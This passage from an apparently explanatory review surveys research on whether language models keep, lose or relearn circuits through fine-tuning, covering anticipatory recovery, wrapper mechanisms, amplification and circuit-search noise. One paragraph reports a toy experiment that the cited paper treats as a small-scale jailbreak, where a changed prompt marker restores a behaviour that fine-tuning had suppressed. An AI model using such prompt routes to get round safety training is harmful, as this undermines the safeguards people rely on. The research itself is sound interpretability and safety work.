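Real training follows the conservation law only approximately. *The Map Behind the Flow* notes that steps of finite size break it. For example, the first relearning step above shrinks the difference between c² and g² by 1%. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) derives a different conserved quantity for training with momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the previous one. The model above also leaves out attention and the other nonlinear operations in transformers.

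### Anticipatory recovery in language models

Forgotten items can also return while a network trains on something else. *Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1995) described this recovery, which Stone and Jupp say is usually small and brief. *Reawakening knowledge* (Yang, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect in language models that trained on the same documents repeatedly in the same order.

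In their main demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 100 news articles. The model trained on one article at a time, taking ten gradient steps on each, and went through the list in the same order five times. After each article, the researchers measured the model's loss (how badly it predicted the text) on all 100.

As expected, the loss on the first article rose while the model trained on the others. But during the second pass, the loss peaked around the 60th article and then fell. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that pass. Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. When they shuffled the order of the other 99 articles on every pass, the loss on the first article kept rising until the model saw it again.

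The fixed order also improved performance on the next article. Over passes two to five in runs with longer extracts, Pythia-1B's loss on each article just before training on it averaged 1.03 with the fixed order and 1.51 with shuffling. The three other sizes tested, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, showed the same advantage. Recovery was much weaker in a 160-million-parameter model. It also appeared, less strongly, in models that started from random weights, so it doesn't require pretraining.

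The shuffled runs are a problem for any simple extension of free-lunch learning to language models, because the model relearned 99 articles from the original set and still got worse on the remaining one. The order of the articles made the difference in this experiment. Yang and colleagues found some evidence that training on one article comes to help the model with nearby articles in the cycle, both earlier and later ones. They also plotted the last layer's weights along their three main directions of change, and the weights traced a helix with one turn per pass through the articles. As the model got closer to training on an article again, the weights moved closer to where they had been when it last trained on that article.

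A toy model with one set of weights that changes slowly and another that adapts immediately to each item produced similar loss curves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why language models show the effect more strongly than other networks. They also didn't look for circuits, so the recovery could have involved old components, new ones or both.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied a related recovery that occurs without a repeating cycle. They trained a transformer on facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people without showing it the old ones again. When the old and new answers came from different sets, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

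The researchers traced the collapse to a shift shared by all the old facts. Early in fine-tuning, every update pushes the model towards the new set of answers, which moves the old facts' internal representations in the same direction. The differences between those facts mostly survive, but the new answers now score higher than the old ones. Later, in the researchers' simplified model, the layer that rescales activity reverses much of the shift, because the shift starts to obscure the details that distinguish the new facts. When the researchers subtracted the shared change from the transformer's logits, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

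In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, recall of old facts returned during training on new facts that paired invented people with random answers, but not during training on new facts about real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, removing the largest single direction of change from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version at equal accuracy on the new facts, so the recovery doesn't seem to come only from undoing part of the fine-tuning.

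This is better evidence than a relearning curve that the model had kept the old facts, because they came back without any training on them. However, Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and they explained the results by one difference between the two kinds of new facts, which also differed in other ways.

### Why speed alone doesn't identify the mechanism

A model may relearn a fact faster because the words or the question format are familiar, even if it has lost the fact. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, separated this effect from retention of the fact in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 576 invented facts. In one condition, the model learned the correct fact. In a second, it saw the same names, answers and sentence formats but never the link between them. In a third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. The model then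 trained on a stream of other facts before relearning the originals.

In all three runs, the model relearned facts it had once learned faster than it learned the matched facts. Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen. Learning a wrong answer first gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question doesn't seem to explain the faster relearning. The model had only partly forgotten the facts, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what the model could still do before retraining.

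Zhou doesn't claim to have found where or how the model stored the facts, and relearning speed couldn't have shown this. For a given optimiser and training set, speed depends on the weights at the start of retraining, not on how they came to have those values. Suppose a second two-part model has never performed the behaviour but produces the same upstream signal for another task. It starts with g = 0 and c = 1.94, like the model that lost the behaviour, so the two follow identical learning curves even though only one is relearning.

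Similarly, a model could already have good copying heads from other tasks without ever having used them to pick out the indirect object in the garden sentence. It might then learn the task quickly by connecting those heads in a new way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which a little fine-tuning on the removed data quickly restored what the model had unlearned. The original mechanism may have survived the unlearning, or the model may have had a good starting point for building a new one.

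Relearning can also be slow when the circuit is intact. Suppose training has almost closed a gate that controls the circuit's output. If the gate is a sigmoid function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) with an input of −10, it lets through less than 0.005% of the signal. The gradients that reach the gate and the circuit behind it shrink by about the same factor, so retraining starts very slowly, but opening the gate by hand would restore the behaviour at once.

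Swapping parts between models can show where a relearning advantage comes from. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that had lost an early language, German in one case, after switching to another. These models relearned the early language faster than models without that experience learned it. The researchers then swapped sections of the encoder, the layers that process incoming sound, between the two kinds of model. Swapping the layers before those that represent speech sounds narrowed the speed gap the most. These early layers therefore carried much of the advantage, but the swap doesn't show whether relearning used their old computation unchanged or built a new one on top of it.

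## Experiments on small models whose mechanism is known

Small models make it easier to tell whether relearning reuses an old computation. If researchers write the original mechanism themselves, or at least control everything the model learns, they know what to look for after further training.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models with a known mechanism for counting letters to study whether fine-tuning deletes an old ability or only adds something on top of it. They concluded that it usually adds a small, local change, which they call a wrapper.

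### Compiled and grammar-trained models

Jain and colleagues made some of their models with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into transformer weights. One program counted the a's in a string of letters. The compiled model had three blocks, each with one attention head and an MLP, and it attended only to the a's. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b's, and they could tell from its attention pattern whether the step that counted a's was still there. Another compiled model sorted the letters of a string in its first block and read off the fifth-largest in its third. They fine-tuned this model to find the letter at a different rank.

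Jain and colleagues also trained transformers with about 3 million parameters to count from examples. The training strings came from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds strings through random choices. Markers at the start of each string set the task, such as counting the a's in the last 40 positions. The researchers varied the share of counting questions about each letter. When 99.9% of the questions were about a's and 0.1% about b's, the model counted b's correctly only 27% of the time before fine-tuning. When 30% were about b's, it counted them correctly 99.9% of the time. The researchers knew what these models had learned to do, but they didn't map which components did it.

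### How a wrapper forms

A wrapper can form when the old ability offers a shortcut to the new task. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. The model could learn to count b's, or it could keep counting a's and add one. If f(x) is the model's count of a's in string x, the shortcut computes g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1 is the wrapper.

Testing the model on strings without this regularity shows which method it learned. Jain and colleagues took the model that had little practice counting b's and fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps at their lowest learning rate. It then counted b's correctly in 99.9% of the strings that allowed the shortcut and in none of the others. Its accuracy on a's, measured on strings without the regularity, fell from 100% to 2.3%. Its answers suggested that it could no longer count either letter, even though the shortcut depended on counting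 a's.

To remove the wrapper, the researchers multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on the old task. This product estimates how much the loss would fall if the weight were zero. They then set the highest-scoring weights or neurons to zero, without further training. In the grammar-trained models, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered accuracy on the new task. In the compiled model, removing one weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points. The model still gave a range of answers, so it wasn't just repeating one common number.

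This is good evidence that the counting mechanism was preserved. The researchers used the correct answers for a's to choose what to remove, so pruning was partly a limited search for the old behaviour, but deleting a handful of neurons is unlikely to create a new counter. A more serious limitation is that the shortcut requires the number of a's, so fine-tuning favoured keeping the old mechanism and its survival is not very surprising.

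### Tests without the shortcut

The old count also survived when it was less useful for the new task. Jain and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the number of a's from each block's output. In most conditions, the probes succeeded at about the same depth as in the original model. Probe accuracy dropped only in models that had little practice on b's and were fine-tuned at the higher of the two learning rates compared. The researchers also trained models to answer wrongly by reporting the number of b's when asked about a's. Probes could usually still find the number of a's in these models.

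Another experiment brought the behaviour back by changing only the prompt. During pretraining, three different markers all meant "count". One, the general marker, appeared with every letter, and the other two appeared only with a's. The researchers used the general marker to fine-tune the model to count b's. Afterwards, the model failed to count a's when the prompt used that marker, but counted them perfectly with either of the others, provided that pretraining had included enough examples of counting b's. The paper treats this as a small-scale version of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. Because the experiment involved no retraining or pruning, it is stronger evidence that the mechanism was preserved than a probe, which can find information that the model no longer uses.

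### How quickly counting returned

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. They used a lower learning rate than in the fine-tuning, because an ability that returns after small changes is less likely to be new. For comparison, they took a model that had learned to count b's and trained it to count a's.

| Model | Steps until it counted a's well |
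|---|---|
| Plenty of pretraining practice on b's, then fine-tuned on b's | 100 to 1,000 |
| Little pretraining practice on b's, then fine-tuned on b's | 3,000 |
| Comparison model that had learned only b's | 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

Models with little training on b's needed only a third fewer steps than the comparison model. Yet pruning had revealed wrappers in models with the same pretraining, so a mechanism that survives may still take many steps to retrain. Models that had learned to give wrong answers recovered about as quickly as those that had undergone ordinary fine-tuning.

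### When fine-tuning damaged the old mechanism

Whether the old mechanism survived depended largely on the learning rate. The rates below are comparable only within each kind of model, because the compiled and grammar-trained models used different optimisers.

| Model | Fine-tuning rate | What happened to the old mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled counter | 10⁻² | The model still attended to a's, and retraining at 10⁻⁴ restored counting |
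| Compiled counter | 10⁻¹ | Retraining at 10⁻³ did not restore counting |
| Compiled letter finder | 10⁻⁴ | Sorting survived, and only the reading step changed |
| Compiled letter finder | 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ | Fine-tuning distorted the sorting step |
| Grammar-trained counter, little practice on b's | 10⁻⁶ | Pruning restored counting for every data mix |
| Grammar-trained counter, little practice on b's | 10⁻⁴ | Pruning worked only if every string had allowed the shortcut, but retraining worked for every mix |

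The compiled counter did not recover when the researchers retrained it at a learning rate 100 times lower than the one that had damaged it. This shows only that small adjustments were not enough to restore it, so some of the original mechanism may have survived.

The fine-tuning data also affected how much of the old behaviour survived. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻¹, the compiled counter never counted a's correctly if any of the fine-tuning strings did not allow the shortcut. If all of them allowed it, the model still attended to a's and counted them correctly in 36% of strings where the shortcut did not work. In the grammar-trained models, mixing pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data helped preserve the old behaviour, and a 50% share preserved it better than 0.1%.

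At 10⁻⁴, the letter finder kept its sorting step and learned to pick out the new rank with 91% accuracy by reading a different position in the sorted list. At 10⁻¹, it reached 99% accuracy even though the sorting step was distorted, so it presumably found the letter by another method, which the paper doesn't describe.

A wrapper also requires later components that can transform the old result. Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, studied electrical networks without such components. Training adjusts how well each connection conducts, and the output is the voltage at one point. After Ibrahim trained a network on one task and then on its exact reverse, the loss on the original task rose from 0.081 to 0.494. The changes were concentrated on the connections that carried the most current, so learning the new task changed the main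 pathways themselves.

### Training on one task, then another, then the first again

Jain and colleagues retrained their models on the old task, but they didn't trace every component through all three stages. Little work since has done this in small models. The closest study compares what a network computes but doesn't identify which components compute it.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained a one-layer network to recognise digits in street photographs. After it had learned all ten, they trained it again on the full set as a control, then without the 9s, and finally with the 9s back in. The network multiplies signals together instead of using the usual nonlinear functions, so its weights give an exact polynomial for each digit's score. If A and B are two versions of the polynomial for 9, their similarity is

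E[A(x)B(x)] / √(E[A(x)²] × E[B(x)²])

where E is the average over random inputs x from a normal distribution. A score of 1 means that the polynomials are the same apart from a positive scaling factor.

After the 9s were removed from training, the polynomial for 9 became almost unrelated to the one the network had learned before. It became similar to that earlier polynomial again once the 9s were restored. The polynomials for the other digits changed much less throughout. The network therefore regained much the same function, but this measure can't show whether it reused old weights.

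Another comparison suggests that, to relearn the 9s, the original network may not have needed anything that survived from its earlier training. The researchers trained a separate network from different random weights and isolated the change that learning the 9s made to it. The original network's similarity to this change fell and recovered in nearly the same pattern as in the earlier comparison. Because the separate network learned a similar function for 9 from scratch, the return of that function in the original network is weak evidence that anything survived.

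The speech models in *Lost but not erased* behaved differently. To measure how much German a model retained while learning French, the researchers connected its current encoder to the original German decoder, which turns encoded sound into text. After 4,000 updates, the pair predicted the next piece of text with 25.9% accuracy, compared with 25.4% when the decoder received shuffled input. The original decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, so the full mechanism was not preserved. Even so, models with early exposure to the language had a 14% advantage in relearning it over models without that exposure. They also had an advantage over models that had started with a related language, so familiarity with similar sounds can't fully explain the effect. Traces of the lost language were mainly in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, which suggests that relearning combined partly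 preserved early layers with rebuilt later ones.

Modular addition would allow a sharper test. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock face. Networks often represent the numbers as points on circles and add them by rotation, using several frequencies. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), three transformers trained on addition modulo 53 from different random seeds all used rotations, but with different frequencies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts.

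The frequencies could therefore help identify whether a relearned mechanism comes from the old one. If a network learns addition, loses it while learning another task, and then regains it with its original frequencies, while networks new to addition settle on other frequencies under the same retraining, then some of the old mechanism probably survived. No published study seems to have run this test. It would also need a control network that keeps training on addition, because *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* reports that models can pick up extra frequencies when training on the same task continues.

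Even a network that fails at addition can contain part of the algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks that scored 0.40% because so many of their training labels were wrong. The researchers extracted the timing of the wave patterns in the weights and used it to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8%. But the researchers supplied the clean wave shapes, so this doesn't show that the failing networks already contained a complete mechanism.

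### How far this carries over to language models

Compiled models have one attention head per block and perform a single task, so they lack the backup heads and shared components that complicate circuits in GPT-2 small. Most of their weights are zero, and Jain and colleagues added a little random noise to make training more stable. This design may partly explain why the wrapper depends so heavily on one weight, since 5 to 15 neurons had to be removed in the trained models. The tasks, such as adding one to a number, are also narrow and simpler than most changes to a language model's behaviour.

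The paper also counts a model as having a capability if a linear readout from some layer gives the right answer, whichever components produced it. A mechanism that had moved to other components could pass this test, so passing it does not show that the original circuit survived.

As a more realistic check, Jain and colleagues pretrained 91-million-parameter models on children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. In the most direct method, they removed all stories with twists from the data and paired some of the remaining stories with an instruction to include a twist, so that the model learned to ignore it. They fine-tuned at two learning rates, then retrained the models on stories with twists. For comparison, they used a model that had never seen a story with a twist in pretraining.

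| Retraining steps | Stories with twists after removal (two learning rates) | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned faster than the model that had never written them, although that model eventually wrote them as often. The individual percentages are rough, because the classifier that detected the twists was 92% accurate and each percentage matches a rounded sixteenth, which suggests that it comes from only about 16 stories. But the loss on twist stories stayed higher throughout retraining for the model that had never written them, which supports a real difference.

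Jain and colleagues didn't report pruning these models, so the evidence for a wrapper is weaker here than in the counting tasks. Probes could still detect from the models' activations whether a story contained a twist, but a model can keep the features that distinguish such stories after losing the mechanism for writing them.

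## Circuits after further training on the same task

Researchers who study relearning need to know how much training changes a circuit when the model never loses the behaviour. Three studies have followed circuits in pretrained language models through fine-tuning that improved the behaviour. Two report that the old circuit survived and got stronger, while the third reports that many of its connections changed.

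### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues studied how models track which object is in which box. A typical prompt lists seven boxes and their objects, starting with "The key is in Box M, the lamp is in Box R", and ends with "Box M contains the". The next word should be "key", and a random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

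The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. None of the fine-tuning data was about boxes, but training on arithmetic improved the models' accuracy on this task.

Researchers found a circuit in Llama-7B that identifies which object is in a given box. It has 72 attention heads, counting a head once for each position where it works. In an example where Box M contains a key, five structure reader heads collect information at the first mention of "Box M". When the label appears again in the question, 20 position detector heads work out where the right object is in the list. Seven position transmitter heads carry this position to the final word, and 40 value fetcher heads use it to attend to "key" and copy it.

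Prakash and colleagues tested whether the middle two groups of heads carry the answer's position in the list by running a second prompt with different objects and labels. When the answer to the second prompt was third in its list, copying these heads' outputs into the run on the first prompt pushed the model towards the third object in the first prompt's list. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because the researchers based that name only on where these heads attend.

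They then ran the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations shared by users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | the same arithmetic, with full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

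The original circuit still works in the fine-tuned models. It reproduces 88 to 97% of their accuracy, and random sets of the same number of heads score about zero. But it accounts for less than half of the improvement. Goat is 16 percentage points more accurate than Llama, while the original circuit alone improved by only 7 points in Goat and 6 in FLoat.

Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching to find which step had improved. Copying the value fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy a lot. Llama could use the fine-tuned heads' outputs, which suggests that the models still encode this information in similar ways. But the value fetchers act last, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier heads.

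### Whether fine-tuning added heads

Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat separately and found a circuit of 175 heads in each, larger than the one in Llama. They concluded that fine-tuning had added components, but much of the difference arose because they included 90 heads in the Llama circuit before pruning it and 200 in each of the other two.

The paper describes the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. Each contains 54 of the original's 72 heads (75%), far more than chance would produce. For example, Goat's 68 value fetchers include 27 of the original 40, whereas 68 heads drawn at random from Llama's 1,024 would include about three.

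Many of the extra heads may have been useful before fine-tuning. When the researchers ran Goat's 175-head circuit in the original Llama, it reached 77% accuracy, 11 points higher than either the smaller circuit or the whole model. They suggest that the whole model also contains negative heads, which make the right answer less likely. Their search could not have found these because it kept only heads that improved performance. *APP* (2025), a paper on speeding up circuit discovery, also warns that automated searches may leave out components that harm performance.

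Goat's circuit scores 77% in Llama and 81% in Goat, a gain of only 4 points, although the whole models differ by 16. Some of Goat's improvement may therefore come from less interference by other heads. FLoat's circuit fits this explanation less well. It scores 69% in Llama and 82% in FLoat, so most of the improvement appears within those heads.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 small on indirect object identification

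Chhabra and colleagues generated 6,360 correct sentences like the garden sentence and fine-tuned GPT-2 small directly on this task for between 1 and 100 epochs. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 10 sentences per step, so an epoch took 636 steps. After each length of training, they searched for the circuit by hand, using the same methods as the original study of this task.

They also ran the original circuit in each fine-tuned model and reported the size of the gap between its logit difference and the new circuit's. In the table, the original circuit's score is the new circuit's score minus this gap, which assumes that the new circuit always did better.

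| Epochs | Whole model | New circuit | Original circuit | Original as share of new | Size of new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 5.0 | 81% | 1.92% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 9.3 | 81% | 1.95% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 13.8 | 90% | 1.98% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 15.8 | 95% | 2.08% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 19.1 | 98% | 2.25% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 22.4 | 98% | 2.41% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 26.2 | 98% | 2.68% |

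The percentages in the last column may be shares of the model's connections. They can't be shares of its heads, since the original 26 heads already make up 18% of GPT-2 small's 144.

Before fine-tuning, the model's logit difference was 3.55, which means it gave "Rebecca" about 35 times the probability of "Mark". After 100 epochs, the ratio was about 450 billion to one. GPT-2 small already got nearly all such sentences right, so training mainly made it more confident. Chhabra and colleagues also measured the logit difference on sentences from the fine-tuning set, some of which the model may have memorised by the later epochs.

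### Three sources of amplification

Chhabra and colleagues call the strengthening of the circuit "amplification". They attribute part of it to new components that do the same jobs as existing ones. The circuit was 40% larger after 100 epochs than after one.

Existing heads also performed their functions better. L9H9, one of the original name movers, attended less to "Mark" and wrote more strongly in the direction that raises Rebecca's logit. Ablating a group of original heads changed the logit difference much more in the fine-tuned model than in the original model, which suggests that the other groups had also become stronger.

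Finally, some backup name movers, such as L10H10, became regular ones.

The table suggests that these sources matter at different times. New components contributed 2.2 to the logit difference after three epochs but only about 0.4 from epoch 25 onwards, even though the circuit kept growing. By then, the original heads could produce nearly the whole effect on their own. But the new components may contribute more than these figures suggest, because the original heads may partly compensate when researchers switch the new components off.

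### Stronger negative heads and more self-repair

The negative name movers also became stronger, and they were still getting stronger in the longer runs. This is odd because they lower the logit of the correct name, while training rewards the model for raising it.

Copy suppression may explain this. If negative heads suppress whatever name earlier heads have promoted, stronger name movers will make them suppress it more, even if the negative heads' own weights stay the same. Giving the fine-tuned negative heads the original model's name mover output would test this. If they suppressed Rebecca no more than they did in the original model, the increase would come from changes in the heads that feed them. Chhabra and colleagues don't report such a test.

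Self-repair grew too. They estimated it for L9H9 from the relation

change in logit difference after ablation ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

Self-repair increased roughly linearly during fine-tuning, until its behaviour changed abruptly. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that training had created more backup heads, partly because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But some of the old backup heads had become regular name movers, which should have reduced self-repair.

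Negative heads could explain at least part of the increase in self-repair. Suppose L9H9 adds 6 to the logit difference and the negative heads respond by subtracting 3. Ablating L9H9 also removes their response, so the logit difference falls by only 3 and the measured self-repair is 3. If fine-tuning doubles both effects, self-repair rises to 6, but the model still makes up for half of L9H9's lost contribution. When all of a model's heads have become stronger, the fraction repaired is therefore more informative than the amount.

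### Amplification with other data and another task

Training on a different task can also amplify the circuit. Chhabra and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.55 in the original GPT-2, 5.39 in a version trained to follow instructions, and 4.5 in one trained on mathematics. A version trained on Wikipedia text had a logit difference of 3.46, so more training on ordinary text doesn't necessarily strengthen the circuit.

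The same researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 small for three epochs on a task in which it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The MLP layers do much of the computation for this task. After fine-tuning, attention head L9H1 still attended to the starting year and promoted it in its output, but about twice as strongly as before (36.7 compared with 17.3). The MLP in the same layer still scored later years higher than earlier ones, and the largest gaps between these scores grew from about 40 to 140.

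The two components therefore seem to have kept their roles. For this task, Chhabra and colleagues used EAP-IG, the automated search that scores edges, and described the resulting circuit as similar to the original. They don't give an overlap score, so some edges may well have changed.

### Arithmetic that the model could not yet do well

Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that such studies are of little use for understanding practical fine-tuning, because the models were already good at the tasks. They chose arithmetic problems on which Pythia-1.4B did badly before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on 80% of the problems and used the rest to find and test the circuits.

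| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 100 | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| Addition and subtraction, numbers up to 500 | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

The researchers built each circuit from the top 5% of edges according to EAP-IG, and repeated the search at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning. They measured change as

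change rate = (1/n) Σ (s_t / S₀) × 100%

where s_t is the number of nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, S₀ is the number in the initial circuit, and n is the number of intervals. The rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while edge changes were concentrated in the middle layers. The early layers changed little.

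Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning, with two alternatives to LoRA, and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Wang, Hu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, mainly by reorganising the connections between existing components.

The way circuits are built probably explains some of the gap between nodes and edges. In a circuit made of selected edges, a node normally stays as long as at least one of its edges does. Suppose a head has ten edges in the circuit, and each independently has a 20% chance of dropping out. On average two edges will drop out, but the head will drop out only if all ten do, and the chance of that is about one in ten million. Edges would therefore tend to change more than nodes even if the changes came only from an unstable circuit search.

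The formula also adds up every change between checkpoints. An edge that drops out of the circuit at one checkpoint and is back at the next counts twice, although the final circuit still contains it. The rate therefore doesn't measure how different the first and last circuits are.

### Whether the edge changes exceed the noise

Wang, Hu and colleagues measured how much a model's circuit changed when they altered the test problems without training the model further. They perturbed between 10% and 90% of the data, for example by changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15, and calculated the edge overlap between the resulting circuit and the one from the original data. Circuits in the pretrained and fine-tuned models were more stable than those in a model with random weights, so the search was finding real structure. But the paper does not compare the size of these changes with the size of those during fine-tuning.

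The two measures can be put on the same scale. If two circuits have the same number of edges and a Jaccard score of J, the edges added and removed between them, as a share of one circuit's edges, come to

2(1 − J) / (1 + J)

Bayat Makou and colleagues found an overlap of 0.39 between repeated searches of Pythia-1.4B, which corresponds to a change of 88% without any training. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56, which corresponds to a change of 56%.

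These figures probably overstate the noise in the arithmetic study, which seems to have used the same test problems at every checkpoint. But small changes in the weights could still push edges across the 5% cut-off. Méloux and colleagues point out that averaging scores over a limited dataset and then selecting edges can turn small fluctuations into structural differences. They suggest that a measure giving more weight to important edges might reveal a stable core.

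Some results suggest that fine-tuning caused at least part of the change. The number of changes fell steadily as accuracy levelled off, whereas constant search noise would have kept it roughly the same. IA3, which trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, also changed fewer nodes and edges. But change rates were highest in OPT-6.7B, the largest model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches agree less in larger models, so the higher rates there could be partly noise.

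Wang, Hu and colleagues also used the edge changes to guide training. They gave larger LoRA matrices to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and compared this with giving them to five random layers. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2% with the selected layers and 81.7% with the random ones. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, it was 82.7% compared with 77.5%, while on multiplication and division the difference was only half a percentage point. The gains on the first two tasks suggest that the edge changes aren't pure noise. But the changes were mostly in the middle layers, so any five middle layers might have worked as well. The selected layers also usually had a different learning rate from the rest, and the paper doesn't say whether the random ones did too.

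The study does not report how much the first and last circuits overlap on the same problems, which could be compared with the overlap after perturbing the data. The overlap between circuits for different tasks would provide a lower reference point. In the same study, the circuit for addition and subtraction shared 51 of its 100 highest-scoring edges with the circuit for multiplication and division.

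A more stable search could also help separate edges that fine-tuning has changed from those that were always near the cut-off. One such method, *Certified Circuits* (2026), repeats the search on many reduced versions of a dataset and keeps only components that appear often enough. It produced highly stable circuits in image classifiers.

### Why the studies disagree

The findings of the three studies overlap more than Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest when they contrast their result with the other two. All three found that most of the original components were still in the circuit after fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues and Chhabra and colleagues could have missed extensive rewiring because they didn't measure edge changes across the whole circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues didn't examine what individual heads do or run the initial circuit in the fine-tuned model, so they could have missed a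 mechanism that kept working despite changes around it.

The search methods differ in what they measure and in how reliable they are. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance parentheses, abandoned edge attribution patching after early tests because the circuits were not faithful enough. Wang, Hu and colleagues had better results, with faithfulness above 70% on every task, but they kept 5% of edges, compared with the 1 to 2% they cite from earlier work.

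Prior ability could still explain part of the difference. GPT-2 small had almost nothing left to learn about its task, and the original heads accounted for about three-quarters of the circuit's gain in logit difference over the first three epochs. Llama-7B started at 66% accuracy, and its original heads accounted for less than half of the gain in accuracy. Pythia-1.4B started lower still and had the most reported rewiring. This pattern is consistent with models building more new circuitry when they have more to learn, but the three studies also used different models, tasks and measures.

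The addition and subtraction tasks would allow a fairer comparison, since the model's initial accuracy fell from 46.9% to 9.9% as the range of numbers grew. If prior ability matters, the circuit should change more for the larger ranges. Wang, Hu and colleagues report that the edges became more concentrated as the range grew, but they don't analyse how the change rate relates to initial accuracy. The comparison would also need equal amounts of training, because they trained the model for two epochs on the smallest range and four on the others.

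For the tasks that the models could already do, the evidence favours the view that fine-tuning preserved the existing mechanism and strengthened it. On arithmetic, the model got most answers wrong before fine-tuning, so it may not have had a working mechanism to preserve. Running the initial circuit in the fine-tuned model would show whether that circuit's connections are enough for the new ability. If they aren't, fine-tuning may have completed a partial method or replaced it with a different one. To tell which, researchers would have to work out what the heads compute in both models.

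Evidence from larger models is inconclusive. The researchers examined OPT-6.7B and Llama-7B, the largest models in these three studies, with only one of the two approaches each. The circuits that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-3B are too large to show whether a particular mechanism survived.

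## Circuits that are damaged and then retrained

When further training rewards the behaviour that a circuit already produces, most of the circuit survives. Training that penalises the behaviour is a harder test of the circuit, and retraining afterwards shows whether the old mechanism comes back. Chhabra and colleagues ran this sequence on GPT-2 small for two tasks, indirect object identification and choosing a later year. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, damaged a model more crudely by deleting half of its neurons, and then retrained it.

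### Three corrupted data sets

Chhabra and colleagues made three altered versions of their 6,360 correct sentences, each meant to disrupt a different step of the circuit.

| Data set | How the garden sentence ends | Step it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Name Moving | "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" (a random name) | copying the indirect object |
| Subject Duplication | "Mark gave flowers to Mark" | suppressing the repeated name |
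| Duplication | "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" (Tim is random) | detecting the repeated name |

The Duplication data had no noticeable effect on the circuit at any number of epochs the researchers tried. They suggest that corruption on this task has to work through the name movers, which these sentences don't target. Another possible reason is that no name repeats before the answer. The heads that detect repeats therefore have nothing to detect, so training is unlikely to change how they respond when a name does repeat.

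This result is a useful control because the model kept its circuit after training on thousands of odd sentences of the same form. The damage from the other two data sets must therefore come from what the model learned from them.

### Training on random names

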